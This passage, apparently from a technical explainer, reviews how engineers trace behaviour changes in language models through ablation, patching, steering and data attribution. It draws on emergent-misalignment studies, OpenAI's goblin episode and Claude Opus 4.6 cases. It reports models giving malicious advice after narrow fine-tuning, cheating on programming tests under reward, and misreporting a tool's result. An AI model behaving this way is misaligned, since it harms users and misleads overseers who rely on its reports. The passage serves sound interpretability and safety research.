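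Each of these comparisons also needs something from the earlier version. CKA, shared SAEs and crosscoders need its activations, so engineers must have kept the weights. Diff Mining can work without the weights, but it needs logits from both versions and, in its present form, requires both to use the same set of tokens. Describing differences in the answers requires only text, which a customer can save in advance. Developers who want to be able to make any of these comparisons later should store the instructions and serving software along with the old weights, since a comparison made after restoring only the weights may find differences that no user experienced.

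## Changing activations to test an internal cause

When a feature or layer differs between two versions of a network, engineers can change its activations while the network runs to test whether it affects the behaviour. They can use ablation, activation patching or steering, and a positive result from each supports a different conclusion.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes one component's contribution. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of a set of dangerous requests, and engineers suspect that one feature is responsible. They run the requests again while holding that feature at a fixed strength. Researchers often use the feature's average strength, which is called mean ablation. If the feature normally varies between 8 and 12, with an average of 10, they would hold it at 10, because a value of zero would be so unusual that it might disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated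 to refusal.

If refusals fall to 30%, the feature was necessary for a good part of them. Barez and colleagues measure necessity as the share of the behaviour that disappears:

necessity = 1 − (rate after ablation) / (rate before) = 1 − 30/90 = 0.67.

If ablating a feature changes how often a chatbot refuses requests, it helps to ablate randomly chosen components of the same size too, because removing almost any large part of a network does some damage. Testing other behaviours also helps. If the chatbot can no longer add two numbers, the feature probably wasn't specific to refusal.

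Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones.

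If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the copied activations were sufficient to produce that answer in that context. If it stays "Rome", the information that distinguishes the prompts lies elsewhere, or at least elsewhere too. Researchers usually repeat the third step for many layers and report

recovery = (patched − target) / (source − target),

where each term is a score, such as how strongly the model favours "Paris" over "Rome". If the score is −4 on the Colosseum prompt, +4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and +2 after patching, the recovery is 6/8, or 75%.

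To study a behaviour change, engineers give the earlier and later versions of the network the same prompt and copy activations from one to the other. Copying from the earlier version tests whether the old activations restore the old behaviour. Copying from the later version tests whether the new activations induce the new behaviour.

"Sufficient" is a modest claim here because the rest of the network is still working, just as a switch is sufficient to turn on a light only if the house has power. Barez and colleagues describe a stricter test, which keeps the suspected components and replaces everything else with reference activations.

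Steering adds a feature's direction d to the activations h,

h′ = h + αd,

where α sets the strength and a negative α subtracts the direction. If the behaviour changes, the engineers have found a lever, but they haven't shown that the network normally uses it. A strong push towards pirate slang would probably stop a medical chatbot from giving sensible advice, but nobody would conclude that last week's bad advice was due to pirates.

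Each result is limited, so engineers need several. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the evidence for a set of components as strong if patching them restores the behaviour, ablating them destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

### Features that rose after harmful fine-tuning

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used steering to test the differences between two versions of a model. They studied a behaviour change in which a model fine-tuned on bad advice about one topic starts to give malicious answers about others. For example, after fine-tuning on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o told a user to rob a bank when they needed money quickly.

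The researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features and compared each feature's average strength before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts. They kept 1,000 features whose average strength had risen, added each one to the original GPT-4o's activations and had another model grade the answers. For the most promising features, they adjusted how much they added so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent. This left ten features that could make GPT-4o misaligned. Subtracting the same features from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced the misalignment.

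The strongest of the ten, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. It had only the tenth-largest increase. An engineer who examined only the nine features with the largest increases would have missed every feature on the final list, which included one with the 573rd-largest increase.

The evidence that the toxic persona feature is a cause of misalignment is fairly strong. The feature's activation rose when the model became misaligned, adding the feature to the original model produced misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. But the researchers chose steering strengths that gave large effects while keeping the answers coherent, and did not match them to the rise that fine-tuning had caused, so we can't tell how much of the misalignment came from this feature. Setting the feature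 back to its original strength in a fine-tuned model would come closer to showing this.

Other features also contributed. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors. Steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviour seen in any of the fine-tuned models.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case. They already knew which behaviour to look for, a model could recognise it, and the fine-tuning had been brief and narrow.

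OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, covers the features that had weakened. The one that had weakened most is normally active at the start of the chatbot's replies. Adding it back lowered the misalignment score below 1% in all the fine-tuned models. But many of the features that worked well as repairs caused little misalignment when subtracted from the original model. Losing such a feature was therefore not enough to cause the problem, and an engineer who tried only the repair would probably have mistaken that loss for the whole cause.

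### Estimating a feature's effect before testing it

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) select features by their estimated effect on a particular answer, or completion, instead of ranking them by how much they changed.

Let L be the model's loss on a completion, which is lower when the completion is more probable. If a feature made the completion more probable, then setting the feature to its average would raise L. Running this test separately for two million features would be too expensive, so the researchers estimate the rise in L with

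δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d).

Here a stands for the activations at one token of the prompt, ā for their average over many prompts, and d for the feature's direction. The vector g is the gradient of L with respect to the activations, so g·d is the rate at which L changes as the activations move along d.

If g·d = −0.3 and the activations are 2 above average along d, then δ = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Ablating the feature would therefore raise the loss by about 0.6, making the completion about 45% less probable. If g·d = 0, δ is zero however much the activations have changed, because moving them along d doesn't affect the completion. δ is also zero if g·d = −0.3 but the feature is at its average strength. Such a feature did not contribute to this completion, although changing it might be a good way to alter the completion.

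The estimate assumes that the slope stays roughly constant between the current activations and the average. Suppose that ablating a feature by setting it to its average would lower a completion's probability from 99.75% to 50%, raising the loss by 0.69. At 99.75%, the probability can hardly rise any further, so the slope is close to zero. If the probability follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, δ is only about 0.015. Dupre la Tour and Mossing suggest more elaborate estimates for such cases, including one that uses the slope at several points along the way.

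The researchers tested the simple formula on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. They collected 35 pairs of completions from it, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt. The other model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they collected 148 pairs from it. For each model, they selected the 100 features with the largest average difference in δ between the bad and the good completions, then steered with each feature.

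For comparison, they also steered with the 100 features whose activity differed most between each model and a well-behaved one. In both cases, selecting by δ found more features that could increase or reduce the bad behaviour, and the average effect was larger.

The same feature ranked first in both cases. The researchers call it "provocative" because it is most active on heated political argument. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The first figure presumably means percentage points, since the well-behaved model showed no misalignment before. Steering alone would not rule out that a push towards extreme language makes any model behave badly. The ranking by δ adds some evidence that the feature was already active on these prompts and made the bad completions more probable.

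This method can help explain why one completion occurred rather than another, but not why the network changed. Both completions in a pair come from the same weights and the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical and random sampling determined which completion appeared. The difference in δ shows which features raised the probability of one completion relative to the other. To explain a change, engineers could compute δ for the same pairs in both versions of the network and look for features whose contribution has grown.

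### From observation to test in a medical model

Ciaperoni and colleagues carried out a full investigation on a version of Qwen2.5 that is very small by current standards, with half a billion weights. They gave it 93 prompts describing urgent medical problems and searched its answers for phrases that recommended urgent care. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice lowered the share of answers that recommended it from 29.0% to 10.8%, a fall of 18.3 percentage points (95% interval 8.6 to 29.0). A control version fine-tuned on correct advice reached 36.6%, so the bad advice very probably caused the fall.

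The researchers then applied a saliency method to the changed version of the network. In one example, it highlighted the word "headache", but the influence of the word "mild" had grown most since the earlier version.

Next they patched layer 22 of 24, where the two versions' activations had differed most. At each step of writing an answer, they overwrote the changed version's activations at that layer with the earlier version's. The urgent-care rate rose from 10.8% to 22.6%, a gain of 11.8 points (interval 2.2 to 20.4). This is about two-thirds of the original fall, although the interval allows for anything from an eighth to all of it. Another model graded the safety of the answers from 1 to 5. The score rose from 1.97 to 3.73, slightly above the earlier version's 3.57, which suggests a full recovery on this measure.

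Reverse patching, which copied one layer's activations from the changed version into the earlier one, lowered the rate from 29.0% to 10.8%. The harmful fine-tuning had lowered it by the same 18.3 points.

The researchers also steered the changed version by subtracting a direction from its activations at layer 22. They had used a probe to find this direction, which separated the two versions' answers. Subtracting it moved the advice closer to the earlier version's, so the direction can be used to change the advice.

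### Did layer 22 produce the change?

In a language model, each layer adds its results to a running total, called the residual stream, and passes it to the next layer. The activations after layer 22 therefore include the results of all of the first 22 layers. If the patch overwrote these activations at every token, the patched network behaved as if its first 22 layers came from one version and its last two from the other, so the four results can be compared as a small experiment.

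| First 22 layers | Last two layers | Urgent-care advice |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 29.0% |
| Changed | Earlier | 10.8% |
| Earlier | Changed | 22.6% |
| Changed | Changed | 10.8% |

Changes somewhere in the first 22 layers were enough to produce the whole fall. Changes in the last two layers may have been enough to produce a smaller one, but the difference between 29.0% and 22.6% is only six prompts. We can't tell from the table which of the first 22 layers mattered. The weights of layer 22 might have caused the fall, or a change in layer 5 might have caused it and layer 22 only passed its effect on. Ciaperoni and colleagues conclude that layer 22 is "causally involved", which is right if it refers to the activations there, but doesn't mean that the change originated in that layer.

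They also patched layer 3 as a control. The urgent-care rate was 7.5%, so it did not recover, and they took this as evidence that the effect was specific to layer 22. I don't think this is a fair control. The two versions have very similar activations in the early layers, so copying them changes little. The patch also leaves the changed version's weights in place from layer 4 onwards. It would therefore fail to restore the rate whether the fall came from layer 5, layer 15 or layer 22.

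Patches at early layers tend to affect the output less. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) copied activations between prompts and checked how many of the model's five most probable next tokens stayed the same. The overlap was 97% at the first layers but about 67% by layer 32. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of models that process speech, uses an early layer as a control. Overwriting activations there had almost no effect. This shows that overwriting doesn't always change the output, but it doesn't rule out that many later layers would work as well as the chosen one.

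Ciaperoni and colleagues had another control, but it is weaker than it first looks. They copied the earlier version's layer 22 into the version fine-tuned on correct advice, whose urgent-care rate then fell from 36.6% to 28.0% instead of rising, though the fall could be chance. The earlier version's own rate was 29.0%, so this is roughly the result one would expect if copying layer 22 simply carries over the behaviour of the version it comes from.

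Engineers would do better to patch each layer in turn and see where the old behaviour starts to return. If only layer 5 had changed, patches at layers 1 to 4 would do nothing and patches from layer 5 onwards would restore the old behaviour. Engineers can also copy a single layer's contribution instead of the running total of all contributions up to that layer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines why models use words that their instructions forbid, tests both the running total after each layer and the output of that layer's attention step alone.

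Controls should resemble the real patch as closely as possible. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) copies activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but has different tokens, and separately patches an equal number of randomly chosen attention heads. For the medical model, engineers could add random changes at layer 22 of the same size as the real patch. If these also raised the urgent-care rate, the content of the earlier version's activations would matter less than it seemed.

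The larger models that Ciaperoni and colleagues tested give better evidence about where the change arose. When they patched layer 13 of 32 in a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, the safety score recovered almost to its earlier level. The last 19 layers still had the changed version's weights, so those layers did little harm on their own, and much of the change must have arisen by layer 13. The best layer to patch therefore varies between models, and engineers probably can't use the result for layer 22 of the small model to decide where to look in a large one.

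The researchers also tested Llama without using its activations, by adding the clause "but it's probably something serious" to the urgent prompts. This significantly raised the earlier version's urgent-care rate, but hardly affected the version fine-tuned on bad advice. The clause had no significant effect on a version fine-tuned on creative writing either, so other kinds of fine-tuning may also make the model less sensitive to it.

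### Unnatural activations

An intervention can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the values of two activations, plotted as a point, always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. One input gives the point (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). If an engineer runs the second input but replaces its first activation with the one from the first input, the result is (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

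Grant and colleagues found that three common methods for changing activations produce unnatural ones. These do no harm if the later layers ignore the difference. But they can activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that real inputs never use, which then produces the expected answer for the wrong reason. The researchers reduced the problem by training one patching method to stay closer to natural activations, but they call this only a first step.

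Researchers can measure how unnatural the changed activations are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for steering, patching and added noise in Google's Gemma 3 model and found that the changes stayed within the normal range of variation. Disturbing the activations at a neighbouring token by a similar amount had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence, so general damage to the network can't explain the paper's result.

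Copying a whole layer from a real run avoids the mixture in the circle example. But when the activations come from another version, the remaining layers still receive activations they never received in training or use. Ciaperoni and colleagues first chose layer 15 of a Qwen3 model with four billion weights, where the versions differed most on a refined measure of similarity. Patching that layer produced several degenerate answers, so they used layer 13 instead.

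### Patching illusions

A hidden pathway can even make an unused activation look important. In the small urgency network described earlier, urgent messages set h1 to 3 and h2 to 1, ordinary messages set both to 0, and only h2 affects the score. Now add a third activation, h3, that is 0 on every real message but would affect the score if it weren't:

y = 2·h2 + 0·h1 + h3.

The network uses h2 to detect urgency. An engineer patches an ordinary message with activations from an urgent one, but only along the direction halfway between h1 and h3. The messages differ by 3 in h1, and the patch splits this difference equally between h1 and h3, adding 1.5 to each and leaving h2 unchanged. The score rises by 1.5, most of the 2 points that separate urgent messages from ordinary ones, so she might wrongly conclude that the network uses this direction to detect urgency.

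Liu and Chen (2026) recount in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this illusion and that Wu and colleagues disputed how often it occurs in practice. To test ways of detecting it, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the researchers could switch them off and see which successful patches depended on them.

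When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", two standard measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying misleading patches in all four models, because these patches tended to be closer to natural activations than the others. The Gemma measurements are therefore less reassuring, at least about hidden pathways.

Liu and Chen propose checking the later layers instead. They restrict each neuron in those layers to the range of values it takes when the model gives the same answer naturally, then measure how much of the decision remains. This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, but was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

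The researchers then applied the test to unmodified models. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights, the figure was about 30% in one experiment on grammar. In that experiment, an algorithm searched for a direction that would make the patch work, but was barred from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Simple patches are probably less likely to mislead than patches optimised until they succeed. However, the test would have missed some illusions.

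### Components that compensate

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. Suppose component A adds 3 to a score, and component B adds nothing while A is working but adds 2 when A is missing. Ablating A lowers the score by only 1. This effect is known as self-repair, and Liu and Chen mention it as a complication for any method that reasons about later layers.

If engineers ablate A while holding B at its value from the intact run, the score falls by 3 points instead of 1. Both results are correct. The 1-point drop measures the effect of removing A from the network, which an engineer needs to know when planning a repair. The 3-point drop measures A's direct contribution, which an engineer needs to know to explain how the network produced its answer.

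### Where to make a repair

Patching can show where to restore a behaviour without showing which weights to edit. Suppose an update changed only the weights of layer 5. Copying the old activations at layer 22 would restore the old behaviour, but so would copying them at any other layer from 5 onwards. Restoring the old weights of layer 22 would do nothing, because the update didn't change them.

A repair can work without undoing the original change. Strengthening OpenAI's helpful-assistant features made the misaligned models behave well, even though weakening many of those features in the original model had done little harm. Engineers should therefore test a proposed edit directly, on prompts that weren't used to choose it, and check that the model's other behaviour stays the same.

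## Tracing a change back to training

A fault repaired in one version of a network can return in the next. To prevent that, engineers need to know which part of training produced it. A single update can involve many datasets and several reward signals, often in successive stages. Restoring the old weights undoes the effects of all of them at once, so OpenAI couldn't tell from its rollback of GPT-4o which one had caused the fault.

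Finding the internal mechanism behind a change doesn't establish what in training caused it. Suppose a chatbot starts to answer some English messages in Russian, and engineers show that an internal feature representing that the user is a native Russian speaker causes the switch. The model may have learned this from faulty training examples that paired English questions with Russian answers, or from a reward signal that favoured answers in the user's native language. Either could leave the same feature in the network, with the same effect when engineers steer the model with it. The engineers need to know which one happened to decide whether to clean the dataset or change the reward.

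### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a long search for a training cause. In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, the company looked into complaints that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for them too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

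With so much traffic, a rise of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come from a change in users' requests, for example after the release of a popular fantasy game.

The words became more common still with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI split the mentions by personality, a setting that adds a system prompt of the user's choice. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblins. The ratio of its mention rate to that of all other responses was therefore

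(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

As OpenAI points out, a fashion among all users would have spread the mentions more evenly. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games, but probably not 78 times as much. The Nerdy prompt is a more serious alternative explanation. It told the model to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness, which could have led it to mention goblins without any special training. The split also leaves a third of the mentions unexplained, because they came from responses without this prompt. Some of those were presumably ordinary answers about folklore or games, but OpenAI doesn't say how many.

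OpenAI suspected its training for the Nerdy personality. It looked at answers the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words. Because each comparison stays within one task, the result can't be due to the words appearing mainly in tasks where every answer scores well.

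OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number of datasets that fits the percentage is 21, with higher scores for creatures in 16 of them. If creatures had no effect on the scores and the datasets were independent, a result at least that favourable to creatures would occur about 1.3% of the time. That is decent evidence that the reward favoured creatures if engineers singled it out in advance, but weaker evidence if they picked it because it stood out among many.

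The audit also doesn't show that the words themselves raised the reward, since answers with goblins may have been more playful throughout. Engineers could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answers again. Either cause could explain the rise, because reinforcement learning makes whole answers more likely, including any words that happen to accompany a rewarded style. The right repair depends on which it was, because a reward for playfulness could soon produce another verbal tic.

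### Spreading beyond one personality

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so it didn't by itself explain why the model mentioned creatures without that prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked these mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt doubled from 4% to 8%, the rate without it might have doubled from 0.05% to 0.1%. Neither a fixed prompt nor a change in ChatGPT's users can explain a rise during training.

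OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour. However, any other reward or dataset in the same training run that favoured creatures would also have raised both rates together.

Experiments on much smaller models show that such transfer can happen but doesn't always. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that mentioned goblins, using a single system prompt in each run. On average over three such prompts, the models then mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under others. When the models had first been trained on goblin answers without a system prompt, the figures were 72.8% and 68.0%. The first stage alone had raised the rate under other prompts to 46.4%, so the second stage added about 22 points there, compared with almost none in models that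 skipped the first stage.

These models learned from example answers, whereas OpenAI's Nerdy training used a reward. Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment with rewards, in which a model learned to cheat on programming tests under one prompt. It cheated about as often under three other prompts, including one that forbade cheating. Transfer from the Nerdy training is therefore plausible, but these results can't show how much occurred in OpenAI's models.

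OpenAI also proposes a feedback loop, in which answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning become fine-tuning examples and strengthen the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as suspicious mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, so the Nerdy prompt can't explain that increase.

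The search shows that GPT-5.5 could have learned the habit from examples, but not that models trained with the Nerdy reward wrote those examples, or that the increase would have been smaller without them.

### What OpenAI's repairs tested

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, the figures above imply a fall of about 66%. Retiring the prompt did not change the model's weights, so the drop is evidence that the prompt played a role, but it is not evidence about the role of the reward.

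OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it added an instruction to its programming assistant, Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can measure how much the instruction suppresses the habit, but this comparison does not show where the habit came from.

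In training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data. If a later model mentions fewer goblins, either step could be the cause. To isolate the reward's effect, the company would have to retrain from the same starting point, changing only that reward, and compare how often the models mention goblins without the Nerdy prompt. Its post doesn't report such an experiment.

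The feedback loop would complicate this test, because removing the reward from GPT-5.5's training would leave the creatures in examples that earlier models had written. Mentions of them might hardly fall, even if the reward had originally caused them. To measure the reward's full effect, engineers would have to remove it from the earlier model's training, let that model write new examples, and train the next model on those. Retraining a large model twice is very expensive, so they would probably use a smaller one, which might behave differently.

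OpenAI's explanation is probably broadly right. The evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured answers that mentioned creatures is fairly good, but the evidence that it spread the habit to answers for everyone else is weaker. OpenAI writes at one point that the evidence "suggests" transfer, whereas The Decoder calls the Nerdy training "the culprit".

### Ranking training examples

OpenAI could search its data for the word "goblin", but when a chatbot plays down medical symptoms, there is no single word to search for, so engineers need another way to find the training examples responsible. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines data attribution as estimating how a model's output would change if a training example were removed or given a different weight.

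A simple method uses gradients. For each training example, engineers compute the gradient g of the model's loss with respect to its weights. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, which makes the example's answer more probable. The engineers compute the same gradient for the answer they want to explain, and compare the two:

cosine = (g_example · g_answer) / (‖g_example‖ × ‖g_answer‖).

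A value near 1 means that training on the example moves the weights in almost the direction that would make the observed answer more probable. A value near 0 means that training on the example should have little effect on the answer, and a negative value means that it should make the answer less probable.

Ciaperoni and colleagues applied this to a reply in which their fine-tuned medical chatbot told a user to relax and wait. The top-ranked training example described shortness of breath and jaw discomfort, possible signs of a heart attack, and its answer attributed them to anxiety or muscle strain. Most of the other top ten examples also had answers that would delay care, in various emergencies.

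The researchers had first searched for training examples whose text resembled the exchange. This search also found a plausible candidate, which advised somebody with chest pressure to wait a few more days. But resemblance is weaker evidence, because an example that gave good advice about the same symptoms would share much of the vocabulary, even though training on it should make the bad reply less likely.

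Gradient rankings can have a similar weakness. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that the top-ranked examples often share words with the query, and that plain word matching can rival or beat influence-based methods at tracing facts. The paper therefore ranks training examples by their effect on a feature, such as one for evil, rather than on one particular answer.

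### Influence functions

The cosine ignores the rest of the training data, which limits how far one example can move the weights. An influence function takes this into account:

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here φ is a measure of the behaviour, ∇φ is its gradient with respect to the weights, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on example z. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move. One example can move the weights further in directions where the loss curves less, because moving them that way raises the average loss less. The result is the rate at which φ changes as z counts for more in training.

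For example, a model might have a single weight θ and predict θ for every input. Its training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)². Training sets θ to the average, 4. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. If φ is the prediction, the influence is −1 × 1 × (−6) = 6. Each example makes up a quarter of the average loss, so removing the 10 should lower the prediction by 6/4 = 1.5, to 2.5. Retraining on the other three numbers gives 2.

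The formula correctly predicts the direction of the effect but underestimates its size, because it extrapolates from a very small change in the example's weight. It also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but training a large network usually stops before that point. A network with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

### Checking a ranking by retraining

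Because of these approximations, the decisive test of a ranking is to remove the top-ranked examples, retrain and see whether the behaviour changes. The control is to remove the same number of examples at random and retrain.

Retraining a model without a particular example to measure that example's effect can take a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a test of 50 examples on the small language model GPT-2. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Random variation between runs can easily hide the effect of a single example. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes retraining from scratch as intractable in most practical settings.

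Researchers can save effort by removing many examples at once. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses results from 100 copies of GPT-2, each retrained on a different half of the data. The influence scores of the examples in each half predict that copy's loss on a test passage. The linear datamodeling score measures how well these predictions match the actual losses.

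In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested rankings on emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour beyond the topic of the training data. They fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then removed a fifth of the examples, chosen by different methods, and repeated the fine-tuning 12 times for each method. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to 44 test questions.

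| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | hardly any change |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| The fifth that a safety classifier rated most harmful | no significant change |
| The fifth that the classifier rated least harmful | about 47% |

The influence ranking predicted the effect of removing examples better than the classifier's judgement of their text did. But removing the most influential fifth prevented only about a ninth of the misalignment, because the remaining examples were enough to cause the rest. Training on only a random 5% of the examples produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set. This is another case of overdetermination, so an engineer who removed the top-ranked examples and saw little improvement might wrongly conclude that the dataset was harmless.

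Paulo and colleagues also found that influence scores from one model helped to filter data for another, but worked best for the model that produced them. A company that ranks its data with a small model should therefore expect some errors when it uses that ranking for a large one.

Other retraining tests have had larger effects. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) scored individual tokens in the training answers and excluded the highest-scoring ones from the loss during new fine-tuning. Misalignment fell by a factor of 23 in a Llama model and 36 in a Qwen model. Excluding the same number of random tokens left it unchanged. *DATE-LM* (2025) uses training data with deliberate errors, such as the claim that the Italian cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. After researchers removed the ten top-ranked examples for each subject and retrained the model, it repeated the errors less often than when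 simpler methods had chosen the examples to remove.

In those experiments, the researchers knew which dataset was bad. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) comes closer to what a company faces after an unexplained change. It traces a harmful behaviour in the open model OLMo 2 to the model's real preference data, which are pairs of answers with the better one labelled. Removing the suspect data reduced the behaviour by 63%, and switching the labels reduced it by 78%. Removing the contributions of certain models that had supplied problematic answers reduced it by 85%. Outsiders could run this test because OLMo's developers publish their training data and intermediate versions of the model, which few companies do.

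Despite successes like these, a ranking still needs to be tested before it is trusted. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data.

### Two odd behaviours in Claude Opus 4.6

Engineers can also start from activations and work back to the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two cases.

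In the first case, Claude misreported tool results. Engineers gave it a problem with the answer 491 and a faulty tool that returned 492, but Claude claimed the tool had returned 491. SAE features related to deception were active, so the engineers investigated whether Claude intended to deceive the user.

An attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how features affect one another and the output, suggested a more innocent explanation, that Claude had already computed the answer while reading the question. That computation activated a feature for numbers ending in 91, which outweighed the feature for numbers ending in 92 activated by the tool's result.

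The engineers also used an activation oracle, a copy of Claude trained to describe activations in words. It described the reply as deceptive, but at tokens after "491". When they had the model write the user's next message, it produced questions such as "hmm, are you sure?". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a related tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. This tool learns to describe activations well enough for a second model to reconstruct them from the text. Its descriptions mentioned deception at the misreported answer but not before it. Activity that starts only after the model has chosen its answer can't have caused that choice, so Claude more likely registered the discrepancy than planned it.

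This explains the reply reasonably well, but not why training produced a model that passes off its own answer as the tool's. Rewarding correct final answers could have caused this behaviour, as could training examples with unreliable tools. Neither account of the case includes a training cause. The mechanism is also inferred from gradient estimates. Engineers could test it by suppressing the "ends in 91" feature, or by giving Claude a problem too hard to solve before it calls the tool.

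In the second case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. One replied in Russian to somebody who was drinking vodka at 3 am while their mother slept in the next room. An SAE feature for Russia became active at the word "next", before "vodka", and the activation oracle's description of the same word included Russian. In all five conversations that Anthropic examined, each with a switch to a different language, the oracle's descriptions included that language long before Claude used it.

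Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne" in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian, so the most obvious cue wasn't necessary. They suspected that some fine-tuning examples paired an English translation of a foreign prompt with an answer left in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to reply in a user's first language based on slight signs of it. They later found training data that matched this description.

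The discovery is better evidence than a general search would have given, because the researchers had predicted what they found, and a large dataset contains many odd things. They write that the data "corroborated" their hypothesis. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a shorter summary of the work, goes further and says the data "caused" the behaviour. To establish causation, Anthropic would need to retrain the model with the mismatched answers translated into English and everything else unchanged, and count how often it still switched languages. The researchers' account doesn't mention such a test.
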